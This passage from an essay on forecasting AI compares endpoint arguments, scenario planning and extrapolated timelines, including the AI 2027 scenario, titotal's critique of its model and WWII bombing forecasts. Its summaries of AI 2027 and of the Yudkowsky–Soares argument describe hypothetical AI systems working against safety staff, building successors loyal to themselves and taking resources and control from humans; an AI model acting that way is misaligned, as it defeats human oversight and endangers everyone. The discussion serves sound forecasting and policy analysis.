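Yudkowsky also claims to know an endpoint without knowing the date. He and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about AI that surpasses humans. In the book's first online supplement, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" (in *Resources for Introduction*), they distinguish easy calls, which someone can predict with confidence from present knowledge, from hard calls, which nobody can.

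*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's companion site, treats the arrival date as hard to predict. The physicist Leo Szilard was the first to see that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and in 1939 he wrote to warn the US government about nuclear weapons. He could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years, however useful that would have been. Forecasters on the website Metaculus have had similar trouble with AI. In 2021 they expected the first truly general AI in 2049, and two years later they expected it in 2033.

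The easy call is the one in the book's title. In outline, the argument for it is:

1. Nobody knows how to make an AI far more capable than humans reliably want what its makers intend.
2. If it wants almost anything else, it will have reason to take resources that people need to survive, and to stop them from interfering.
3. People will not be able to prevent it from doing so.
4. Therefore, if anyone builds such an AI, everyone dies.

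This argument has much the same form as the one for full automation. In both, a single force is supposed to overcome any obstacle, so the details of the route are not supposed to matter. That force is competitive advantage in the argument for full automation and superior ability in this one. But Barnett and colleagues write of full automation that "we should be glad", while Yudkowsky and Soares expect human extinction.

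They also disagree about whether people can prevent the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares predict what will happen *if* someone builds the AI, and they want humanity to act before anyone does. If Barnett and colleagues are right that people cannot permanently hold back a technology with such large advantages, acting could only delay it.

### From a technology to its consequences

Neither side can get from the existence of a technology to a verdict on it without further premises.

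Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring great material abundance and medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. This would be good for most people only if AI systems kept serving human purposes and people who could no longer earn a living had some other claim on what the machines produce. *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's reply to the case for full automation, quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that human wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years.

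Barnett's company, Mechanize, argues that people will not have to depend on wages. It notes that rich countries already redistribute income on a massive scale through taxes and welfare programmes, which suggests that the wealthy cannot keep everything. Drago replies that today's states have strong incentives to look after people whose work they need. He says that in most countries that live off oil or other natural resources, the rulers profit and ordinary people suffer. Mechanize can cite Qatar as an exception, but it would need a reason to expect such exceptions to become the norm. Which outcome occurs depends on political institutions, and the argument for full automation gives no basis for predicting them.

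Yudkowsky and Soares have to justify a different step, because superior ability only implies that an AI will achieve its goals. A chess program's goal is known to be winning, but critics of the book dispute what goals a very capable AI would have. The starting position also matters. People begin with control of the power stations, the data centres and the weapons, which may or may not be a larger handicap for the AI than a missing queen is for a chess program. There is no rating system for such a contest because none has taken place.

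Their prediction also depends on the order of events. If researchers learn to control an AI's goals before anyone builds one that could defeat humanity, the first premise will no longer be true. So the prediction is easy to make only for someone already confident that researchers will not succeed in time.

### What an endpoint forecast leaves out

The most obvious omission from Dafoe's theory is the date. Perry's arrival in 1853 supports the theory, but a correct prediction in 1650 that Japan would have to adopt modern weapons would have been of little use to anyone alive at the time.

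Barnett and colleagues call full automation inevitable but want to bring it forward. Drago finds it odd that they are recruiting engineers for something they think will happen anyway. The two positions are consistent, because people can hasten an inevitable event. But Barnett and colleagues want automation sooner because earlier cures would save lives, so by their own reckoning a great deal depends on the path, including its timing.

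Bostrom says that the consequences of gaining every possible capability may depend on the order in which people gain them. Dafoe gives the example of seatbelts, which engineers could have developed before cars became common instead of decades afterwards. Many people who work on AI safety similarly hope to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, a strategy called differential technological development.

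Dafoe supports the strategy but has doubts about how often it can work. Someone has to find two feasible technologies that others aren't already pursuing, then foresee the consequences of each well enough to choose between them. Finding even one is hard, since anyone who can reliably do so could build a very profitable business.

Full automation also doesn't determine who owns the machines. A few companies or a government could own nearly all of them, or ownership could be spread widely. Drago wants developers to build AI systems that each serve one person and to make capable models run on hardware that small groups control. Even if AI then did every job, people would have an income from it and some power over how others used it.

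*Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to Barnett and colleagues, accepts that technology largely shapes society but argues that the route matters because of the damage done along the way. Its example is the British Empire. Britain was too small to rule such distant territories forever, so independence was predictable for the United States, Canada and India. The American colonies won theirs quickly, while Canada's came through a slow and peaceful transfer of power. India's displaced millions and left hundreds of thousands dead, and India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. Even if "independence" was the right forecast for all three, the people living through it would have cared far more about these differences.

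### Why a forecast with no date is hard to refute

Suppose one forecaster says that full automation will certainly come, another says it never will, and an observer thinks they are equally likely to be right. If twenty years pass without full automation, how far the observer should move towards the sceptic's view depends on how soon the first forecaster expected it.

If that forecaster expected a 10% chance of it each year until it happened, the chance of twenty years without it was 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Under the sceptic's forecast, the chance was 100%, so the observer's confidence in the first forecaster should fall from 50% to 0.12/(0.12 + 1), or about 11%. If the first forecaster expected only a 2% chance each year, the chance of twenty years without it was 67%, and the observer's confidence should fall only to 40%. A forecaster who never gave a rate can therefore always claim afterwards to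 have had a low one in mind.

Some people who predict full automation give a date, which makes their predictions easier to test than a claim that it will happen eventually. Erdil, for example, forecasts that AI will be able to do all remote work by around 2045.

Drago also complains that Barnett and colleagues can adjust which technologies count. They could say that any technology people never develop, or that a government brings forward by decades, must not have offered a decisive advantage. Barnett and colleagues come close to this when they argue that one generation of restraint on human cloning is weak evidence because any advantage would take decades or centuries to appear. They may be right about cloning, but they don't say how many generations of restraint would change their minds.

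The position could be tested, so Drago goes too far in calling it unfalsifiable. Someone could list technologies with large advantages and no close substitutes before looking up what became of them, then count how many were permanently prevented. AI that replaces workers would already be on the list, since Barnett and colleagues named it in advance.

The prediction of extinction is even harder to test directly. Nobody can check it until someone builds the AI, and if it is correct, nobody will survive to confirm it. Evidence therefore has to come from weaker systems, and people disagree about whether those are a good guide to stronger ones.

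### Whether societies can choose another endpoint

Drago and the AI researcher Jan Kulveit reject the idea that people have so little control. Drago argues that societies have steered technology before, and Kulveit argues that they may become much better at it.

One of Drago's examples is the Moon landing, for which the US government developed technologies that the market would not have produced for decades. This shows that a determined government can make a technology arrive sooner. Barnett and colleagues could accept this, because they already agree that people can speed up or delay a technology, which is different from preventing it forever.

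Drago also points out that people in ancient Mesoamerica made wheeled toys but not carts, although they built good roads and could at least have used wheelbarrows. This counts against the claim that useful technologies appear soon after they become possible. It is less of a problem for Dafoe, who would expect that a society could go without a useful technology until a competitor arrived.

Drago's best example is renewable energy, because it directly addresses the argument about substitutes. Barnett and colleagues say that countries could restrict nuclear power only because coal, gas and other sources could replace it. Drago replies that people can create a substitute where none exists. Renewable energy used to be far too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, but governments and investors supported it anyway, costs fell as production grew, and it became competitive.

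Drago thinks AI that assists people could follow the same course. Workers who are afraid of losing their jobs will pay for tools that keep them employable, and because there are many more workers than large companies, the firms that make those tools will get feedback and improve them faster. But he thinks developers need to start soon, because workers who have already lost their incomes won't be able to buy the tools. He also hopes that powerful systems for narrow purposes, such as DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, could provide many of the benefits of more general AI.

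The comparison with energy has a weakness. Solar panels and coal plants both produce electricity, and manufacturers can make every part of a solar panel cheaper. But a worker with an AI assistant still needs a salary and sleep, and cannot be copied. In jobs where only cost and speed matter, assisting workers will probably not remain a close substitute for replacing them once AI can replace them well. In 2025 Drago could also say that assistants were more useful than autonomous agents, but agents have improved a great deal since then. His case is stronger for work where customers insist on a person or the law requires one.

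Kulveit's objection doesn't depend on finding a substitute. He agrees that humanity is not very coordinated now, but thinks it has been becoming more deliberate. A civilisation that could form intentions and carry them out could choose among possible technologies. Assuming that humanity will never do so means assuming that its past poor coordination will continue indefinitely.

If Kulveit is right, Dafoe's argument could fail too, because competition forces a group to adopt a technology only while some rival is free to adopt it first. An agreement that bound every serious competitor would remove that pressure. Barnett and colleagues would answer that competitors are more tempted to break an agreement when the advantage is greater, and full automation might offer the greatest advantage of any technology so far. Kulveit himself describes a race between people trying to improve coordination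 and people trying to make human labour worthless. If so, the endpoint would depend on which group succeeded first.

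## The case for writing out the path in detail

If the endpoint depends on which group succeeds first, a forecaster has to think about the order of events. Military planners faced this problem in the 1950s, when Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, began writing scenarios about nuclear war. No two nuclear powers had ever fought one, so he had no past cases to consult. Kahn described imaginary crises move by move, which made officials consider how such a war might start and stop, and what would be left afterwards.

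In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote that a scenario should show how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each participant could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. A scenario can do this even if it is unlikely to happen.

Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, adapted the method for business. In the early 1970s oil companies planned mostly by assuming that demand would keep growing as steadily as it had for two decades. Wack's team asked who would supply the oil, and examined the exporting countries one at a time. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves, but it would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves were smaller and it would want a higher price for them. No exporter had both the oil and a reason to pump as much as the demand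 forecasts required.

In 1972 the team told Shell's managers to expect a sharp rise in the price of oil, probably before the exporters' price agreement ran out at the end of 1975. It also wrote out the comfortable alternative, business as usual, and noted that it would require three miracles. Explorers would have to make very lucky finds, exporters would have to drain their reserves to suit their customers, and wars and accidents would have to leave supplies uninterrupted.

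In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Arab exporters cut production and stopped selling to the United States, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Shell's scenarios had identified why exporters might prefer to sell less oil at a higher price, which nobody could have seen from a chart of demand. The scenarios had not predicted the war, the embargo or their timing.

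Wack wanted scenarios to change how managers saw the oil market, so that they would recognise a shock when it came and react quickly. He did not want managers to treat the scenarios as forecasts. In two 1985 articles in the *Harvard Business Review*, he argued that forecasts are often accurate but fail when a company most needs them, because they usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today. Most of the evidence that the scenarios helped Shell comes from its own planners, so it is hard to say how large the benefit was.

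Governments still write scenarios for this purpose. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British government's science office published in June 2026, combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures. The scenarios leave out anything the British government might do, so that officials can test a policy by adding it to each. GO-Science expects the real future to include elements of several, so the five are not meant as competing predictions.

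### Scenarios offered as forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, uses scenarios to predict. He wrote *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He first wrote a history of 2022, then assumed it had happened and wrote a history of 2023, and so on to 2026. He complained that most authors know the ending first and arrange events to reach it, whereas reality "proceeds from past to future."

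In his scenario, companies turn language models into fun but erratic chatbots in 2022. In 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and the hype is "insane". The hype fades in 2024, while the United States and China fight over chips and AI-written propaganda spreads. In 2025 an AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. Developers also get better answers that year by letting models run for longer instead of making them bigger. AI assistants finally become useful in 2026, and by then the internet has split into territories with their own censorship and propaganda.

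Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge from this story quickly. It diverged less than he had feared, although several events came in the wrong year and the propaganda mostly did not appear. He had meant to continue the story to some kind of conclusion, but stopped at 2026. In his unfinished draft of 2027, AI took over the world, even though his median date for transformative AI was then about 2029. Writing the story forwards led him to an earlier date than the one he gave when asked directly.

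The year-by-year method tends to produce stories with too few surprises, unless the writer adds some on purpose. Suppose that every year has a 30% chance of a major surprise, such as a war or a market crash. Any one year will most likely have no surprise, so a writer who always chooses the most likely continuation will write five calm years. But the chance of five calm years in a row is only 0.7⁵, or 17%.

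*AI 2027* took much more work than Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, on which he spent about two months half-time. In an interview published as jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he estimated that the new one took five people more than half a year of full-time work. They began with the present, wrote each period in turn until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. For 2025 and 2026, they relied heavily on "extrapolating straight lines" in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. More than 100 people commented on a draft in December 2024, including congressional staff and people at Washington think tanks. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

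When the drafts reached the stranger parts of 2027, the team stopped to play war games and took ideas from what the players did. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the exercise, which takes 8 to 14 people about four hours. It begins in April 2027, just after an American company has built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The team chose that date because they consider it the last point in the scenario that is anywhere near a robust prediction. After that, governments start to consider extreme moves, and the outcomes vary widely. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others, and a few games have escalated to a world war.

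In the published story, the fictional company OpenBrain uses each AI model to help build the next. By early 2026, Agent-1 has made OpenBrain's algorithmic research 50% faster. China pools its AI companies' efforts and, early in 2027, steals Agent-2. OpenBrain then runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, each working at 30 times human speed, but because experiments still need computing power, algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI. Agent-4 does research better than any human. OpenBrain's safety staff find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, while the Chinese project is only a couple of months behind.

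The two endings depend on what OpenBrain and the US government do next. In the "race" ending, they keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, they shut Agent-4 down and build models whose reasoning people can check. Humanity survives, but a small committee controls the most powerful AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, without aiming for it, and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* reports that the slowdown ending was harder to write because they had to start from such a difficult situation.

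The year in AI 2027's title was roughly the one its authors thought most likely for human-level general AI, though their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. The pace of events within 2027 was closer to a median guess, but they thought events could plausibly move five times slower or faster. None of them expected the exact story to happen. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that its probability was "extremely small", but he expected broad similarities.

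### Why detail might help

A detailed account can show that a plan or prediction contradicts itself. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes one such contradiction, which the team found while writing a later scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. The team wanted the agreement to come before either country had an AI better than the best programmers. But neither government would trust the other without a way to check for cheating, and much of the technology for that did not exist. The team added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and also changed their view of what governments should do now.

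Wack had used the same technique when he asked what business as usual would require. The AI Futures Project recommends asking, at each point in a story, whether everyone has already done what best serves their interests. A treaty might look stable until the writer asks how each country would try to get around it. A writer whose plan is to "beat China" to human-level AI has to say what the United States would do in the year or so before China caught up.

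Leaders do not always follow their incentives, however. A personal insult might change a president's policy without changing the country's interests. The project accepts that people sometimes act against their interests, but asks writers to explain why when they do. This will catch careless assumptions, but a story in which everyone behaves sensibly may still be a poor guide to politics.

Detail also shows how separate trends affect each other. In *AI 2027*, better models speed up research, which makes them more valuable to a thief. By early 2026, China could speed up its own research by almost 50% by stealing Agent-1. OpenBrain therefore has to worry about foreign spies while its security is still that of an ordinary technology company. A forecaster who extrapolated research speed and security spending separately could miss this problem.

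Kokotajlo's favourite example came from a war game in which a player suggested using very capable AIs to invent a reliable lie detector. The American and Chinese leaders could then question each other's officials every day about whether they were breaking a treaty, which made a treaty much easier to reach. But the president in the game also used the machine to test his own staff's loyalty, and many of them failed, which led to a coup and a countercoup. The team had not considered lie detectors before that game. The example shows why someone planning a treaty might want to find out whether such machines are possible, though it isn't evidence that they are.

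Sometimes the only benefit of writing out a path is that it raises a new question. While writing his 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo wondered what chatbots would say when asked about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull, approved answers, and that customers would then demand more personality. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he thought to ask only because the story had reached that point. He considers scenarios a complement to ordinary forecasting, in which people give probabilities for specific events.

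A dated story can be checked long before its ending. *AI 2027* forecast that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, by mid-2025 and 80% by early 2026. The best agent at the time had scored 38%. Someone who doubted that AI would take over in 2030 could use these forecasts to check years earlier whether the story was going wrong.

These early checks are less informative about the later chapters than they appear. The chapters on 2025 and 2026 largely extend existing trends in a straight line, so a good match in those years mostly confirms that those trends continued. The most disputed claim in the story is that AI research speeds up enormously once AI does most of it. A sceptic could accept every benchmark score up to the end of 2026 and still reject that claim.

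Two people who have written scenarios can compare them and find where they first differ. They may agree about the next three years but disagree about whether AI will then rapidly improve itself or gradually change the economy. That gives them something specific to argue about and a date by which they should know more. People who only say they expect a "fast" or "slow" takeoff may never discover whether they disagree.

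For this reason, Kokotajlo and his co-authors offered $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. By mid-2025 they had received about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo thought most were poor. In one, everything stayed normal until a superintelligence suddenly escaped from a data centre. In another, a speech by the Pope led to world government. He particularly wanted detailed stories from optimists, and complained that the heads of AI companies described a wonderful future without explaining who would control the AI or how they would make it safe.

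The AI Futures Project wrote some of the alternatives itself. *AI 2027* has one dominant American company, OpenBrain, but by early 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for the lead. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. But if one small group writes most of the alternatives, they will probably share its assumptions.

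The AI Futures Project also admits that scenarios have drawbacks. A story gives every event the same apparent certainty, because it would be awkward to write that a government nationalises AI "with 38% probability". Readers can't easily tell which details matter to the outcome, and may argue over ones that don't. Writers may become too attached to a future they have described at length, a danger psychologists have studied in experiments. The project puts probabilities and caveats in footnotes and supplements, but these don't help readers who skip them.

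### Tracking a scenario

In the AI Futures Project's mid-2026 forecast update, Kokotajlo described how he uses a scenario after publishing it:

1. Write a detailed, concrete path for how the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly on that path. If they are, estimate how fast they are moving along it compared with the story.
4. Move the rest of the forecast earlier or later to match.

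If events move at a fraction s of the story's speed, something due t months after the start should take t/s months. The group estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed of *AI 2027*, depending on the measure. Kokotajlo used 75% and concluded that an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's human programmers, would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. Both dates are consistent with the story's Automated Coder arriving about 20 months after publication, around the end of 2026, since 20/0.75 is about 27 months and 20/0.6 is about 33.

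The story matters most in step three. A forecaster with only a curve can see that progress is slower than predicted, but a scenario also helps them see that events have gone in another direction. If AI research had stalled while governments took over every laboratory, a new date for the Automated Coder would not have corrected the forecast. However, the method does not specify how far events must depart from the path before the writer should abandon it, and someone who has spent a year on a story may be slow to do so.

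Step four is an extrapolation, because Kokotajlo measures the average speed so far and assumes it will continue, much as METR does with its curve of task lengths. The average can also hide large differences between parts of the story. In mid-2026 the group thought its chapter on coding had been accurate but saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the story had predicted would happen by then. Dividing by 0.75 would give a new date for the merger too, but China's government may have made a different choice.

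### titotal's critique

*AI 2027* came with a supplement on its dates, *Timelines Forecast*, and code for simulating when AI would become a "superhuman coder". The supplement's main forecasters were Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the supplement. He had been ready to ignore the scenario and wait for it to fail, but it kept spreading, and he thought readers were mistaking a simple model for rigorous research.

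His main objection concerned the shape of a curve. One of the supplement's methods extended METR's time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder. Each forecaster gave about 40% probability to a version in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

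The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, however long it is at the start. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters also treated the 10% as certain, even though changing it would have moved the dates a lot.

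Lifland said a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, 80 times Jurkovic's figure of a month and a half. titotal found that on the accelerating curve, with an extra allowance for AI speeding up research, this difference moved the date by only about six months, from the middle to the end of 2026. On METR's plain exponential, it moved the date from 2031 to 2035. So the choice of curve affected the date more than the disagreement about the required horizon did.

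titotal found other problems. When he ran the simulation backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up research by 3% to 30%. The supplement's preferred method started from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the code did not use that curve, and the forecasters had entered their own dates instead. A graph that the authors had shared widely as their prediction did not come from the model at all.

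He then drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible argument about which data to ignore. They put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. He did not endorse any of them. He advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and to avoid any that would do serious harm if the forecast was wrong.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, promised corrections and agreed that the graph did not represent the model. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not move their overall median much, then changed this to say that it might. He also called their forecast "(unfortunately)" the best in the world and challenged others to do better. He said titotal's advice about uncertainty was hard to follow without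 at least a vague idea of how likely the various possibilities are. Another commenter asked which better models people should base their decisions on.

Lifland was right that a decision about the future needs some estimate, even a vague one, but titotal did not have to supply another curve, because an honest estimate might be a very wide range. Titotal was also right about how much the curve's shape mattered. Lifland's group published a new model in December 2025, and one reader who set it to plain exponential growth did not get an Automated Coder until 2042. In mid-2026 the group listed disagreement about the curve's shape as one of the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons, and gave more weight to the speedup programmers get from AI.

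The critique weakens the case for the scenario's dates more than for its sequence of events. If superhuman coders came in 2035, a company might still use them to speed up its research, and a rival government might still steal them. But someone who read *AI 2027* as evidence that these events would happen by 2027 was relying on an extrapolated curve.

The story in turn affects the curves. In AI 2027, the trend lines bend upwards once OpenBrain's models are doing much of the company's research, because the causes of progress have changed. Deciding when the bend should start requires an account of who does the research and with what. A forecaster who rejects detailed paths and extends METR's line unchanged is also making an assumption, namely that AIs doing research will not change the rate of progress very much.

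### A path to aim for

AI Futures Project's next large scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation. In its "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the six authors do not think people can prevent superintelligence, but think people can slow it down enough for the world to get ready. Their plan includes more openness from AI companies and spreads power among more companies and countries.

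According to Timewell, a Japanese website, *AI 2040* gives Plan A only a 3% to 15% chance and gives the highest odds, 25% to 50%, to "Plan D", an all-out race. *AI 2040* is a plan rather than a forecast, so it can be worth following even if governments will probably ignore it. It also makes little sense to judge the plan by tracking whether its events happen. If no treaty exists by 2030, governments will have rejected the advice, but it could still have been good advice.

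A better test is whether the plan would work if governments tried it. The AI Futures Project compares a policy scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. A builder must produce a good blueprint to be considered, but that is no reason to hire him. One reader of *AI 2040* thought its plan had a gap. It leaves AI companies in private hands, and he doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence, and feared it enough to sign a treaty with China, would allow that.

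## The case that neither can be reasoned out far in advance

A plan like the one in *AI 2040* is only useful if its writers can work out, years ahead, roughly what governments will face. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil doubt that anyone can. When Patel interviewed them in April 2025, Besiroglu said that many of their disagreements with people who expect a sudden transformation rest on a deeper question of how much anyone can learn about the world by reasoning.

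The question of how much reasoning alone can achieve applies to AIs as well as to forecasters. If reasoning is very powerful, a data centre full of brilliant AIs could invent new technologies with little outside help, and a careful person could foresee much of what would follow. If most knowledge instead comes from experiments and from using things, both the AIs and the forecaster will have to wait for results. Besiroglu takes the second view, so he expects a slower and more widespread transformation and distrusts plans for it. He called war games about AI "somewhat futile" because many of the policies they suggest may later look silly.

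Erdil gave AI safety research as an example. He said that if developers had stopped in 2016 and studied safety with that year's computing budgets, they would have discovered none of the things that later proved useful. That goes too far, because in 2017 Paul Christiano and others showed that an AI could learn a task from people's judgements of its behaviour. They used simulated robots and old video games, and developers later used the method to train chatbots. But nobody could have found out in 2016 how a chatbot would respond to such training.

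Erdil wanted better institutions that could adapt, rather than a detailed plan, because he thought people would learn so much during the transition that plans made beforehand would be obsolete. Patel, who had also recently interviewed two of the people behind *AI 2027*, had changed his mind so often that he reached a similar conclusion. He favoured spreading decisions among many people and opposed large central moves that depend on one theory being right, such as nationalising the AI companies.

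### Britain's forecasts of bombing

Besiroglu suggested using the record of war planning to judge how well people can reason in advance. Erdil gave the example of British forecasts before the Second World War. The government expected air raids to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties within weeks, but Erdil said that Britain had fewer in six years of war than it had expected in the first three weeks.

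According to *Problems of Social Policy* (Titmuss, 1950), an official history based on government papers, officials estimated casualties by multiplying the tons of bombs Germany might drop by the number of people each ton would kill or injure.

Estimates of the daily tonnage of bombs Germany could drop rose between 1924 and 1939. According to the book's opening chapter, *The Expected Attack*, the worst German raid on London in the First World War had dropped three tons. In 1924 planners assumed 100 tons on the first day of a new war. By 1937 the Air Staff thought Germany could drop 644 tons a day, and might open with 3,500. In March 1939 the Air Ministry expected an average of 700 tons a day for the first fortnight.

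The estimated number of casualties per ton of bombs hardly changed for years. It came from sixteen night raids on London in 1917 and 1918, in which about 21 tons of bombs had apparently caused 1,088 casualties, or 52 per ton. The Air Staff rounded this to 50 and assumed that a third would die. *The Expected Consequences*, the next chapter, lists problems with this figure. Another official source put the tonnage at 24.5. British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush into a shelter had caused another 28. Correcting only these points lowers the rate to about 38 per ton. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the 50 had come from, but they went on using it.

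That year a committee assumed sixty days of attack and arrived at 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured. The outcome was very different:

| | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest day's bombing of London | 3,500 tons | 1,184 tons at most, by Germany's own claims |
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |

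Erdil's comparison is correct. At 700 tons a day and 50 casualties a ton, Britain would have had about 490,000 casualties in the first fortnight, but it had about 295,000 in the whole war.

*Arithmetic of Stress*, the chapter that compares the forecasts with events, attributes their error mainly to the assumed casualty rate. The tonnages support this. At 50 casualties per ton, the casualties in the sixty-day forecast would have required 36,000 tons of bombs. *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45*, an appendix to the history, estimates that Germany dropped nearly 35,000 tons in 1940 alone and 71,000 by the end of the war. Germany therefore dropped enough bombs, but a year later and much more slowly than officials had feared. These tonnages are uncertain, but Germany claimed higher ones, which would make the true casualty rate even lower.

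Erdil attributes the error partly to bombers switching to night raids, which were less accurate, to avoid being shot down by day. Titmuss agrees that day raids caused about 50% more casualties per ton, but thinks this explains only a small part of the error, because the estimate of 50 casualties per ton was itself based on night raids. He suggests other causes, including a lack of research into the effects of high explosive and an exaggerated view of German air power. The forecast may also have been less accurate because it prompted government precautions, such as evacuation, that saved lives.

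The case supports learning from events, but it doesn't show that the casualty rate was unknowable. At the end of 1938, officials raised their estimate from 50 casualties per ton of bombs to 72, based on a few raids on Barcelona that March. About six months later they received figures for Barcelona covering almost all of the Spanish war. The city had suffered 17.2 casualties per ton from 730 tons of bombs, almost exactly the rate London would experience. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether everyone who needed the new figure had seen it.

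### Whether the bombing forecast had the right endpoint

Patel objected that bombers had become about as destructive as people feared. One night of firebombing killed 84,000 people in Tokyo. When American planners chose targets for the atomic bomb, they had to pass over about a dozen cities because firebombing had already destroyed them. Erdil replied that this took years, whereas the British government had expected such destruction within weeks.

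Patel is right about one endpoint, since by 1945 an air force could destroy a city in a night. But British officials also expected bombing to break a nation's will quickly. A group of psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, and the head of London's police asked for 17,000 soldiers to control crowds fleeing the city. The mass panic never came, and Germany, which suffered much heavier bombing than Britain, fought on until Allied armies occupied it.

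Even a correct forecast of the endpoint would have been a poor guide for officials in 1938, because they had to decide how many hospital beds to provide for the following year. The Ministry of Health's calculations ranged from one million to 2.8 million beds, and it also sent a million burial forms to local authorities.

Officials gave much less thought to people who would survive but lose their homes. In the autumn raids of 1940, a typical ton of high explosive on a large city left about 80 people homeless temporarily and another 35 permanently. For each civilian killed, bombs drove 35 people from their homes. The size of the problem surprised the authorities. By June 1941, bombing had made about 2.25 million people homeless, at least temporarily.

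The fear of bombing may also have made Britain less willing to fight. Winston Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine "frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London" if they quarrelled with Hitler. Britain had other reasons to avoid war in 1938, so nobody can say how much the forecast mattered. But the forecast also helped to justify evacuation, which worked even over short distances. The casualty rate in London's outermost boroughs was about a third of the rate in the centre.

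### What could someone in 1500 have done?

Besiroglu, crediting Robin Hanson, raised a broader difficulty by asking what someone in the 1500s, knowing only what people knew then, could have done that would predictably benefit the world today. In Marginal Revolution's *Rob Wiblin asks about historical contingency* (2013), Wiblin asks a similar question about a very clever person who is not a monarch. The blog's reply is that safe choices are hard to find even with hindsight. A seemingly obvious improvement, such as better monetary policy in the 1930s, might have changed which country built nuclear weapons first.

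Hanson's own version, in Overcoming Bias' *Future Influence Is Hard*, is set a thousand years ago and makes the task easier by letting the person know that an industrial revolution will probably come within a few thousand years. Hanson thinks they still could not do much about it, except perhaps slightly improve the prospects of their family or nation. Knowing that a change is coming is not enough to influence it if a person can't predict how any of their available actions would affect it.

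Patel offered the British campaign against slavery as a counterexample, because he thought much of the world might still have slaves without it. Erdil replied that industrial economies had made slavery inefficient, and that Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s without British pressure. Patel pointed out that perhaps a fifth of the people under Roman rule were slaves, and that a historian he had interviewed linked this to how developed the Roman economy was. This makes it harder to believe that economic progress ends slavery by itself. However, the abolitionists were fighting something that existed in their own time, and Hanson accepts that people can influence the next few decades.

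Christiano has considered whether a message sent back to 1700 could have made history go better, and it seems that one probably could (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). But the sender would know what had happened since 1700. Hanson's question is difficult because the person has to choose without that knowledge.

For AI, the gap may be years rather than centuries. Patel made this point to Erdil, who agreed that people now have far more influence over the future than people did 2,000 years ago, but thought that influence was still quite low. Hanson asks anyone who thinks the present is special to give concrete reasons. In *Are we living at the hinge of history*, the philosopher William MacAskill finds some strong arguments that this century is unusually influential, but doesn't think they make it likely that this is the most influential time ever.

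In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson said early work would make sense if AI appeared all at once and nobody could influence it afterwards. If the average wait were 200 years and every year were equally likely, AI would have a half-percent chance of arriving next year, which he agreed was high enough to justify doing something now. But he thought AI would improve gradually, with plenty of warning, and was at least a century away, so starting a field of research now would be like asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war.

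Hanson's comparison depends heavily on when the field will be needed, because his rule is to build up a field shortly before then. If AI can do all remote work by 2045, as Erdil expects, it is not too early to start a field that takes twenty years to mature.

### Preparing without a detailed forecast

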